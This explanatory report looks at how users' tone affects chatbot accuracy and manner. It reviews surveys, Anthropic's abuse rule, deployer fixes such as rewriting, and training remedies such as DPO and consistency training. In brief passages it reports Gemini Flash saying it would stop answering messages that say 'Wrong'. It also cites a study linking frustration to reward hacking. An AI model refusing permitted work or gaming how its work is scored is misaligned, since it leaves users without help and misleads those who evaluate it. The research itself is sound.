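According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 24% of US adults used chatbots daily in February 2026 and another 25% used them less often, which is roughly 130 million people in total. About half of these people don't use a chatbot daily, so they have little reason to study a guide to using one. The developers' guides are also technical documents, and a person who wants help with a letter to a landlord is unlikely to look for advice among instructions for programmers.

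Advice on courtesy would have to change well-established habits, whether it told users to drop "please" or to be polite. The polling company YouGov found that 35% of respondents say they always or often use phrases such as "please" and "thank you" with AI assistants, while 26% say they never do. The share who say they always or often do was higher among people with management responsibilities (49%) and those who think of AI as a personal assistant (55%).

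People's accounts of their own manners may also be unreliable. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* labeled only 6% of conversations polite or deferential. The two sets of figures cover different people and products, and someone who often says "please" may still write many messages without it. Even so, a campaign could easily overstate its success if it relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed how they write.

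These figures don't measure how many people have read a prompting guide or taken a course in using AI, or whether their prompts improved afterwards. A useful trial would randomly assign people to take a short course or not, then compare the answers the two groups get from AI on their own tasks a few weeks later. Testing people at the end of the course would mostly measure whether they remember it.

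### Where the figure of one in three comes from

In mid-November 2026, several outlets reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) attributed the claim to a new report, which comes from a company called Searchable. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, an article on the website of the local radio station NEWStalk 870, quotes the report's main figures. Over the previous year, 33% of users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words that Americans sent to the three chatbots were derogatory.

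NEWStalk 870 calls the research a survey, which suggests that Searchable asked people about their behavior. But according to the Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), Searchable analyzed millions of anonymized messages that US users sent between September 2025 and September 2026. Neither article explains how the company obtained private messages, determined users' age and sex, or judged whether a chatbot had solved a problem. A count of swear words may also include some aimed at something other than the chatbot, such as a broken printer or an employer.

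One in three sounds far higher than the 0.9% of conversations that *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* labels rude, but the two figures measure different things. If each conversation has a probability p of being rude, the chance that a person is rude at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.009, the chance of at least one insult reaches 33% after 44 conversations, which is less than one a week for a year. For someone who has a conversation every day, it reaches 96% in a year. About half of American users use a chatbot daily, so if rudeness were evenly spread, the figure would have been well above one in three. If both sources are roughly right, a minority of users probably account for most of the insults.

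Searchable also found that chatbots solved 24% of users' problems when the user was insulting and 35% when the user was not. People mostly insult a chatbot after it has failed, and a problem it has already failed to solve is likely to be harder than average. This could explain the difference, which NEWStalk 870 presents as evidence that politeness gets results.

Differences in how hard the users' problems are could account for the whole gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots solve 45% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If two-thirds of civil users have easy problems, the chatbots solve 35% of civil users' problems. If only 30% of insulting users have easy problems, the chatbots solve 24% of theirs. These results match Searchable's two figures. To measure the effect of rudeness itself, a researcher would have to send polite and insulting follow-ups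 to the same failed answers.

### Following advice at the moment of need

According to 葉, 52% of the abusive messages in Searchable's data came after a chatbot failed to carry out instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it refused a request or lectured the user. Advice to stay calm would therefore have to work on people who have just been let down, often when they have a deadline. Better answers would remove many of the provocations without requiring more self-control from users.

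Calm users can also leave out necessary information. Many participants in the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues did so, even though they were in no danger themselves. A guide that tells people to include all their symptoms doesn't help someone who can't tell which details count as symptoms.

A frightened parent is even less likely to stop and look for a guide. Advice can still help if people have practiced it beforehand until it became a habit, as they do with first aid. It would have to be very short, because "Say what happened, when, and to whom" is easier to remember in an emergency than a page about roles, formats and tone.

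### What guidance does well

Much of the advice in prompting guides applies whatever a model's quirks. For example, "Write a letter to my landlord" leaves out what the landlord did, what the tenant wants and how friendly the two are, which any writer, human or machine, would need to know. Including these facts will help with this year's model and next year's, so this advice easily meets the first two conditions.

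Stating a goal or giving examples also makes a request clearer. "Make this shorter" could mean cutting a tenth of a report or nine-tenths, and adding "so that it fits on one slide" shows how much to cut. Someone who wants product descriptions in the house style can paste in two good ones, which is usually easier than describing the style.

NEWStalk 870 offers three more tips: start a new chat when the conversation goes in circles, skip both polite and rude preambles, and say exactly what was wrong with an answer. The last is the most valuable, because a user who writes "You left the delivery charge out of the total" instead of "That's wrong, you idiot" tells the model what to fix, not only that it made a mistake. Users who feel better including the insult can do so, as long as they also include the correction.

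Guidance like this takes a developer very little work, since a few employees can write a page once and use it for every model the company releases. Readers spend far more time on it in total. If a million people each spend ten minutes on the page, that adds up to about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. That time may be well spent if the page teaches them to explain what they want, but not if it teaches them to work around a fault that the developer could have fixed once for everybody.

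### Better prompts as a remedy for unequal answers

Zhou and colleagues, who built the FABLE dataset, object to the extra work that less fluent users must do, but they also suggest better prompts as a remedy. These positions are compatible in the short term, because someone who needs a job application tonight can't wait for a new model, and advice on prompting the current one helps them. As a lasting solution, though, better prompting gives the most work to the people already at a disadvantage.

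How much users could gain depends on which part of their writing is weak. Content and mechanics had the largest effects in FABLE, and both are fairly easy to improve. Someone with limited English can add details in simple sentences and use a spell checker. Vocabulary and organization take much longer to learn, and reading a page of tips doesn't improve them.

For many people, the best advice may be to write the request in their own language and ask for the answer in English. The requests in FABLE, for example, were clear in the original Chinese. A Chinese speaker who follows this advice avoids the problem entirely, as long as the model handles Chinese about as well as English. The advice would be less reliable for languages in which models have had little training, and it doesn't help users judge whether the English answer is good.

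### Rules about cruelty toward models

Some advice on tone is about how people ought to behave. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new rules on abusive behavior toward the company's models, effective 12 November. The rules prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as quoted in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026). The prohibition targets extreme, deliberate abuse, according to *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026). Everyday frustration, criticism, disagreement and legitimate testing are still allowed.

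Press coverage made the rule sound stricter than it is. NEWStalk 870 told readers that Anthropic was warning users not to swear, and that abuse would be cause for a ban. Swearing at Claude over a broken formula is ordinary frustration. Sood reports that the main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone. Anthropic could still ban a user, because its *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules.

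The policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product, so a customer who abuses a shop's AI assistant may break a rule set by a company they have never heard of.

葉 reports that Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, welcomed the change because it would give users a better experience with chatbots and discourage contempt that might spread to dealings between people. The first reason depends on whether civility improves answers, which Searchable's data can't establish. The second could justify a rule even if tone had no effect on the quality of answers.

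The rule does not make courtesy a condition of a good answer. A blunt or irritated user is within the rules and should get as good an answer as anyone else. Ending an abusive conversation is also very different from giving worse answers. The user can see that the conversation has ended and knows to look for help elsewhere, but someone who gets a careless answer may act on it without knowing that a calmer message would have produced a better one.

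## Correcting for tone with system prompts and rewriting

A business that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but can change what the model receives. It can tell the model to ignore the user's tone, rewrite each message in neutral words before the model answers, or ask the question in several phrasings and combine the answers. The evidence is strongest for rewriting, though most of it comes from short math and science problems. Telling a model to ignore emotion is cheaper, but in a test on eight models, the instruction increased the effect of emotion more often than it reduced it.

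### Telling the model to ignore tone

The deployer can add a sentence or two to the system prompt asking the model to set the user's tone aside. The user's words still reach the model unchanged, so this method works only if the model can follow that instruction.

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The researchers used a model to rewrite 900 problems in school mathematics, simple arithmetic and science, each in six emotional styles, while keeping the numbers. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles an hour, so he ends up 18 × (8 − 5) = 54 miles from home. In the version expressing disgust, the trips are "nauseating" and the speed is "pathetic". A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, solved the original but answered this version with 234, the total distance Elvis drove.

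They then gave eight models a system prompt with the instruction "Ignore any emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language". The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the wording was emotional. The last column shows how much of the loss disappeared when a second model rewrote the problem neutrally instead.

| Model | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction | Share of loss recovered by rewriting |
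|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 | 3.7 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 3.4 | 125% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 4.6 | 109% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.9 | 2.5 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 44% |

With the instruction, the average loss rose from 2.5 points to 3.1. Mistral Small was the only model that clearly benefited. The changes for Llama, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were about half a point or less, which could easily be chance. The other four models lost between 1.2 and 2.4 points more than before.

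These figures are gaps between the original and emotional versions. A gap can widen because the instruction improved answers to the original problems, so the instruction may not have made answers to emotional messages any worse. But it failed to make most models treat the two versions alike, which was its purpose.

One possible reason is that emotional words and facts often share a phrase. In the problem about Elvis, he has to "slobber his way back east", and a model that ignores the whole phrase as dramatic language also misses the change of direction. An insult in a separate sentence would be easier to ignore, but Zhao and colleagues found that separate emotional sentences barely change accuracy, so the instruction could do little to improve it.

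Deployers may instead tell a model to stay calm. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, gave two small models emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts, with and without the system prompt "You always remain calm and composed." A larger model then labeled the emotion of each reply. With the system prompt, the share of angry messages that received an angry reply fell from 17.8% to 5.7% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Across all emotions the prompt changed little, because both models already tended to reply neutrally and professionally.

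Zhang and Zhong studied the manner of the replies and did not check whether the answers were correct. They found that a small program reading the model's internal activity could still detect the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest. A calm reply is therefore poor evidence that the user's tone has stopped affecting the model.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

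An instruction may reduce the effect of tone even if it doesn't mention tone. In two Pennsylvania State University studies on the same 570 questions, tone gaps were mostly smaller when Kumar and Dobariya asked for step-by-step reasoning than when Dobariya and Kumar asked for only the letter of the answer.

| | Tone gap, letter only | Tone gap, step by step | Accuracy in worst tone, letter only (%) | Accuracy in worst tone, step by step (%) |
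|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 | 71.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 | 89.4 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 | 60.5 | 85.3 |

The large accuracy gaps between tones nearly closed for the two cheaper models, and their accuracy in the worst tone rose by 15 and 25 points. If the instruction caused this, it works very well for small models.

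The comparison can't establish that, because other things changed between the studies. Kumar and Dobariya used new prefixes, switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning, and set the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero for three of the models. Even the letter-only format is partly an inference, because Dobariya and Kumar quote that instruction for their 50-question test but mention only "instructional text" for the 570 questions.

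Switching off hidden reasoning may explain why the gap grew for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model had used hidden reasoning in the first study, the second study replaced one kind of reasoning with another instead of adding reasoning where there was none. The 1.2-point increase is also only about seven questions out of 570, so it may be due to chance.

A proper test would use the same prefixes and settings with and without the instruction. Dokme and colleagues made this comparison on emotionally worded problems and found a much smaller benefit. Averaged over the three subjects, twelve open-weight models lost 4.7 points to emotional wording without a step-by-step instruction and 3.5 points with one. Six leading models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, lost about 1.8 points either way.

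The two sets of results may be compatible. Dokme and colleagues' models could reason even without the instruction, whereas a model that can reply only with a letter can't reason in its visible answer. The benefit in the Penn State studies may therefore come mostly from removing that restriction. A deployer whose system prompt requires one-word answers from a small model should probably remove that requirement before trying anything else.

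Step-by-step reasoning uses far more tokens than answering with a single letter, which takes about one. ChatGPT-4o's step-by-step answers averaged between 223 and 291 tokens depending on the tone, and ChatGPT-5-nano's averaged about 1,200 to 1,380.

### Rewriting the message first

In rewriting, a second model turns the user's message into a neutral version, and the answering model sees only that version. Kumar and Dobariya suggest such a "canonicalization layer" for businesses, software that converts every message to a standard form, but they did not test one.

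Dokme and colleagues built their rewriting model from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 126,000 training examples, nearly half of which showed how to turn an emotional problem into a neutral one. The special training mattered because ordinary Llama models, when asked to change a problem's tone, sometimes gave away the answer, left the tone as it was or corrupted the numbers.

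| Average accuracy (%), no step-by-step instruction | Original | Emotional | Emotional, then rewritten neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 12 open-weight models | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics, 6 leading models | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Simple arithmetic, 12 open-weight models | 86.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Simple arithmetic, 6 leading models | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| Science, 12 open-weight models | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
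| Science, 6 leading models | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 |

Rewriting recovered at least three-quarters of the loss in five of the six rows. In the sixth, school mathematics with the leading models, it recovered about a third. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the original mathematics problems and 95.8% on both the emotional and the rewritten versions.

The researchers report that rewriting fixed 70% of the wrong answers caused by emotional wording (4,488 of 6,388). This headline figure leaves out problems that a model solved in emotional form but got wrong after rewriting, so the averages in the table are a better guide.

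Ordinary rewording did not cause the original loss. When DeepSeek-V3 made the problems longer without adding emotion, accuracy changed by little more than one point on average, in no consistent direction. Bureaucratic and mock-Shakespearean versions did not lower accuracy either. But unemotional descriptions of decay and grime lowered two small models' accuracy by about 3.5 points, so a filter that removes only emotional words would miss some distracting text.

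Some of the measured loss may come from rewriting that changed what the problems mean. In one original problem, children stand 8 to a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, for a total of 280 children. The fearful version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". A reader could reasonably take that to mean 7 rows in total and answer 56, which Dokme and colleagues would count as an error caused by emotion.

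Most of the problems are also short stories about someone else, so they don't read much like messages to a chatbot. Dokme and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how plausible each one was as a real user's question. The loss was between 2.2 and 2.6 points at every level except the least plausible, where it was 5.2. This suggests that artificial wording does not explain most of the effect, though it provides little evidence about medical or legal questions.

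### When rewriting removes a clue

A user writes, "my mama be dizzy on them new pressure pills and now she scaring me, she not making no sense, what do i do". A rewriter might turn this into "My mother is taking new blood pressure medication and feels dizzy. What should I do?" The new version is calm, grammatically correct and shorter.

It has also lost two facts. In African American English, "be dizzy" means that the dizziness keeps happening, which "feels dizzy" does not convey. The rewriter has also treated "she not making no sense" as a complaint, when it may describe sudden confusion. Someone who suddenly becomes confused needs an ambulance, because they could be having a stroke or have dangerously low blood pressure. The answering model is told only about mild dizziness, so it may reasonably suggest sitting down and calling the doctor's office.

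Something similar happened in one of Dokme and colleagues' science questions. The original describes splitting water with sunlight and says that the hydrogen will serve as fuel. The sad version gives the hydrogen only "a fleeting, artificial purpose", and the neutral version made from it mentions no use. The right answer was that the supply of clean resources will increase, which depends on the hydrogen being used as fuel. The model they tested still chose correctly from the four options, but a user who asks an open question gives it no options to choose from.

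Automatic checks catch only some of these losses. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites sensational text in milder words, then uses another model to test whether the result contradicts the original. The rewritten message about the mother would probably pass, since it leaves things out but contradicts nothing. Checking whether everything in the original follows from the rewrite would catch the missing confusion, but it would also flag every emotional phrase that the rewriter was supposed to remove.

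A deployer could send the model both versions, which preserves the clues but also brings back the tone. This is probably the better choice for health questions, because missing an emergency does more harm than a small drop in average accuracy.

Faulty rewrites can also cancel out the benefit. Dokme and colleagues found that neutral rewriting changed the content of 2% to 3% of problems. They replaced the faulty versions they found, so the gains in the table leave out most of this damage. If e is the share of messages that are emotional, G is the gain on those messages and D is the damage across all rewritten messages, then

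net gain = e × G − D.

Suppose that 2.5% of rewrites are faulty and half of those turn a right answer into a wrong one, which lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. For the open-weight models on school mathematics, removing the emotion from emotional messages raises accuracy on them by 3.9 points before counting faulty rewrites. Rewriting every message therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 32% of messages (1.25 / 3.9) are emotional. For the leading models, the gain is 0.8 points, so rewriting every message lowers accuracy even if all of them are emotional. A deployer should therefore rewrite only the messages that seem to need it, and with a strong model it may do better not to rewrite at all.

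### Unclear messages and weak English

Rewriting can also make a vague or clumsy request clearer. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) used about 4,900 real English conversations in which a user showed dissatisfaction with an answer. A model read each conversation up to that point and rewrote the request that had led to the bad answer. A chatbot then answered the rewritten request, and GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was better than the original.

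| Model that rewrote | Model that answered | New answer better (%) | New answer worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6 | 56.7 |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8 | 31.8 |

These figures overstate what rewriting does on its own. They compare a new answer with an old one that had disappointed the user, so a second attempt at the same request might often be better too. The figures also depend heavily on the answering model. With Llama 3 8B as the rewriter, changing only the answering model raised the share of better answers from 36.5% to 58.9%. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the same model would have to answer both the original request and the rewritten one.

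GPT-4o's new answers were still worse about a fifth of the time. The rewriter may guess wrong about what the user wants. One user in the study had typed only "Ruleta Casino", which could be a request for the rules of roulette, a place to play or a computer program. If the rewriter picks one of these, the new request will be clear but may not be what the user meant. Guessing is easier with more context, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 78% in conversations of fewer than five turns to 83% in longer ones. The rewriter can also leave a request alone if it seems adequate, which makes it less likely to spoil messages that were already clear.

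Sarkar and colleagues cite people with limited English as a reason for their work, but their main results group conversations by topic, not by the user's fluency. For these users, correcting spelling would remove only part of the disadvantage that Zhou and colleagues measured. A good rewriter could also improve vocabulary and organization, but it would have to guess at any details the user left out.

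Rewriting also needs care with learner English and dialect because the rewriter has to understand them first. Reviewers found changes of meaning in Lee and colleagues' learner-English questions, which shows how easily a model can make mistakes when it rewrites. This is a good reason to let users see and correct the rewritten request.

### Asking in several phrasings

The third method is to rewrite one message in several styles, perhaps formal, plain and brief. The model answers each version separately, and the deployer's software combines the answers, for example by choosing the most common one. A phrasing that happens to mislead the model then has less influence on the result.

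*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a well-known method called Ask Me Anything, which turns each input into several question-and-answer prompts and estimates how far to trust each result. Sadrieh's tests on four models help explain why combining the results could work. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that fails on one question may therefore succeed on the next, and no single neutral template is best for all of them.

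Asking the same question repeatedly in the same words evens out the random variation between a model's answers, but every attempt contains the same insult or misleading phrase.

Voting helps most when the phrasings fail on different questions. If each of three phrasings has an independent probability p of getting the right answer, a majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.82, this is 0.91, a gain of nine points. But a model usually gets some questions right and others wrong however they are worded. Suppose it always gets 75% right and 15% wrong, and each phrasing has a 70% chance of success on the remaining 10%. A single phrasing is still right 82% of the time overall. Voting raises accuracy on that 10% of questions from 70% to 78%, which raises overall accuracy to only 82.8%. If each phrasing had only a 30% chance on those questions, voting would lower accuracy.

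There is some evidence that combining results across phrasings also makes a model's confidence more reliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction to a robot-control model. Combining the results brought the model's confidence closer to its actual success rate, and using more phrasings generally helped. However, software can average a robot's movements because they are numbers, which it can't do with a chatbot's advice.

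For written advice, another model has to choose between the answers or merge them. It may favor the longest one, or leave out a danger that only one answer mentions. If one model wrote all the phrasings, they may also share a mistake. In the example of the dizzy mother, five rewordings that all omit her confusion would produce five similar answers and a false impression of certainty.

### What the deployer has to pay for and test

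| Method | Model calls per message | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore tone | 1 | Almost none |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 1, with a longer answer | Time to write out the reasoning |
| Rewriting | 2, or 3 with an automatic check | The answer can't begin until the rewrite is ready |
| Five phrasings | 7 (one to write them, five to answer, one to merge) | Three stages in sequence |

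A small rewriter makes the second method cheaper, and the model can generate the five answers in the last row at the same time. Users will still notice the wait, especially in a chat window, where they expect the first words almost immediately.

Every deployer also has to repeat the work. As Sadrieh points out, methods applied after training require new effort for each task, prompt or input. An instruction that suits a math tutor won't suit a bank, and a rewriter trained on arithmetic may fail to identify which words matter in a mortgage complaint.

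These corrections leave the model as sensitive to tone as before. If the bank cuts the instruction about tone while shortening its system prompt, or a new team connects the model to a mobile app without the rewriter, the effect of tone returns. The bank's corrections also don't protect people who use the same model through another company's product.

Testing may be the hardest part for a small business. Suppose a new instruction makes 10% of the answers in a test switch between right and wrong. With N questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.1 / N). The business needs about 1,000 questions for an improvement of two percentage points to be twice its standard error, and about 4,000 for an improvement of one point. Each question needs a known right answer and a version in every tone of interest, and the business has to rerun the test when the developer updates the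 model.

A large bank can pay for this and has real customer conversations to build the questions from. A dental clinic that rents a chat window for its website has neither the staff nor enough conversations, and it may not know which model it is using. It also can't safely rely on another company's result, because in Dokme and colleagues' test, the same instruction almost eliminated the loss for Mistral Small but increased it by nearly two points for Mistral 7B, a smaller model from the same developer.

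## Training models to give the same quality whatever the tone

Developers can train a model to respond more consistently to different versions of the same request. In experiments on small and medium-sized models, such training has made models express less distress when criticized and made their answers depend less on wording. None of these experiments measured whether a model becomes equally accurate whatever the user's tone. The training can also spread a wrong answer to every version of a question or remove reassurance that a frightened user needed.

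### Where the sensitivity arises

Nobody has shown why a threat or an insult makes some models get more questions wrong. Dobariya and Kumar's "routing" explanation is a conjecture that the tone of a prompt steers the model toward one internal mode of reasoning or another.

Researchers have found traces of emotion in the internal activity of open-weight models. Zhang and Zhong, for example, could detect the user's emotion there long after the model had begun its reply. Such traces don't necessarily affect the answer. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) reviews research showing that they influence how models classify and express emotions, but reports no evidence yet that they affect wider behavior. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sofroniew and colleagues that links frustrated behavior to reward hacking,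 in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. If that link holds, a hostile conversation could make a model's work worse as well as change its manner.

The evidence is better on which stage of training matters, at least for one kind of sensitivity. Soligo and colleagues studied the distressed language that some models produce when a user keeps rejecting their answers. They gave nine models various tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them they were wrong. Some rejections were neutral, and others were aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic."), disappointed or sarcastic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. When a second model scored a sample of 260 responses, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

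Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 5 or higher for expressed distress in over 70% of eight-turn conversations. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one conversation it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Google's Gemini models also expressed a lot of distress, but models from other developers scored that high less than 1% of the time.

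Soligo and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. A model without post-training doesn't reliably answer chat messages, so they gave each model the opening of a reply and let it continue. The openings came from 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, some cut off before any emotion appeared. Another model reworded all the openings to make them less typical of Gemma's style.

Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo behaved much alike. Post-training made Gemma express more frustration and the other two less. From neutral openings, post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% before post-training and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The exact rates are uncertain because 6% and 2% represent only about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500, all from ten openings. But the direction was the same in the other settings tested.

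Post-training can increase or reduce a model's reaction to criticism. Soligo and colleagues could not tell which part of Gemma's post-training was responsible for its reaction, because they had no access to the details of that training.

A model's distress and its accuracy may have separate causes. Gemini 2.5 Flash became self-critical in these conversations, yet tone barely affected its accuracy in Dobariya and Kumar's test, or its predecessor's accuracy in the test by Cai and colleagues. But those tests used single questions, whereas Gemma's distress took several turns to build up. In one reply, Gemini Flash wrote that it would stop answering messages that said "Wrong" or "Incorrect", which a user would experience as a loss of quality.

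### Three remedies for Gemma's distress

Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it at the start that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement after each rejection. In three-turn conversations, average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher. No model outside Google's two families reached that rate even without reassurance.

The researchers used the reassured model to produce training data. They kept conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, then deleted the reassuring text, which left examples of calm replies to plain criticism.

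They used 650 of these replies for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The training did not reduce frustration, and one version slightly increased it.

The third remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. Each pair here had a calm answer c and a frustrated answer r. Let Δ(c) and Δ(r) be the changes in the logarithms of their probabilities since training began. The method minimizes

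loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(c) − Δ(r)]),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each pair. The loss falls as the calm answer becomes more probable relative to the frustrated one. Imitation raises the probability of calm answers without directly penalizing frustrated ones, which may be why it did less.

After one pass through 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all the evaluations. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary questions, longer conversations and hostile tones. (The 10.5% left by reassurance comes from three-turn conversations only, so the two results are not an exact comparison.)

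These figures measure expressed distress, not accuracy. Many of the puzzles had no solution, so the model would have failed them whether it sounded calm or distressed. Training Gemma to be calmer did not lower its scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. But the researchers did not compare those scores across users' tones, so the trained model's accuracy could still vary with tone as much as before.

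The training also did little once a response was already very distressed. When the trained model had to continue such a response, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher.

Soligo and colleagues would prefer a fix earlier in training. They worry that training a model not to express distress could hide whatever produces it, and that a more capable model might then act on it without visible warning. In Gemma, they found signs that the training changed more than what the model expressed. Measurements of its internal activity showed less negative emotion, and the training worked only if it could alter layers well before the output. They don't assume the same of stronger models.

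### Training on many phrasings

The most direct way to make a model's answers depend less on wording is to train it on more wordings. A developer takes a request with a known good answer, rewords it several ways, and trains the model to give that answer to each version. For tone, the versions could be the neutral, rude, frightened and halting messages about painkillers.

Sadrieh tested this method on ordinary rewordings. He trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several human-written templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks. Training on a random mix of all the wordings raised scores, which measure overlap with a reference answer, by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with training on a single wording.

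Training on more wordings generally helped, though each extra one added less. Training on a single wording did not work nearly as well, and no method of choosing one matched training on all of them. The best wording for one small model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of the datasets. This suggests that developers should train on a range of tones instead of trying to find the best one.

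The higher scores did not make answers steadier from one wording to the next. Sadrieh measured this with the variance of the scores for each question. In the simplest case, where every answer is right or wrong and a share p of the wordings lead to a right answer, the variance is

p × (1 − p).

A model's variation score on a question is 0.25 if it succeeds with half the wordings and 0 if it succeeds with all or none. Sadrieh left out questions that a model failed in every wording, because the score of 0 would make the model look perfectly steady.

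### Merging gradients

Sadrieh traced part of the problem to how training combines different wordings of a question. Each training step computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows which way and how strongly to change it. If a batch includes several wordings, each produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them. When one gradient would raise a parameter and another would lower it, the two partly cancel.

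In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two wordings produced gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

Conflicts in 57% of parameters are fewer than chance would produce. Sadrieh's datasets had about five usable wordings each. If each wording pushed every parameter up or down at random, all five would push a parameter in the same direction only 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or 6%, and 94% of parameters would have a conflict. The wordings therefore agree on much of what the model should learn, as one would expect when they have the same meaning.

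Sadrieh's main merging method, Prompt-TIES, replaces the average with three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's numbers to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the numbers with that sign and ignore the rest.

Suppose three wordings would change a parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.7. The ordinary average is +0.1, so the parameter would hardly move. The total, +0.3, is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the two positive changes and moves the parameter by +0.5. A second method, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

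Both methods roughly halved the variance on the two small models, which had 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion model also gained accuracy, while the 1-billion model lost some compared with the best alternative. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters.

Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a training method that uses less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. He used LoRA for both larger models and full training for both smaller ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The larger models also had less room to improve, because their variance was already less than half that of the smaller ones.

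Reducing the variance in a model's answers across wordings can make them more or less accurate. If a model answers a question correctly in half its wordings, halving the variance could raise that share to about 85% or lower it to about 15%. Sadrieh examined six questions on which ordinary training on many wordings had given very unsteady results. After merging, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of these questions, but one of those four answers was wrong.

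### Consistency training

Training on many phrasings compares each answer with a correct one. Consistency training compares the model's responses with each other. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its general loss as

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ].

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, such as calmly and rudely. The function f gives the model's response, either its output or its internal activity, and d measures the distance between two responses. E is the average over many requests and pairs of presentations. Training adjusts the model to reduce this average distance.

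Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.8 when the user is calm and 0.6 when the user is rude, and the loss is the difference between the two, 0.2. The loss falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.8, but also if both become 0.7 or 0.1.

To rule out the bad solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency and for good answers together:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × consistency loss,

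where λ sets how much consistency counts. If it is too low, the model stays sensitive to tone, and if it is too high, the model may give up accuracy for agreement.

Another solution is bias-augmented consistency training, which researchers developed to reduce sycophancy. The developer saves the model's answer to the calm request, then trains the model to be more likely to give that answer to the rude request. In the example, this would raise the 0.6 toward 0.8 without pushing the 0.8 down. The method needs no human-written answers.

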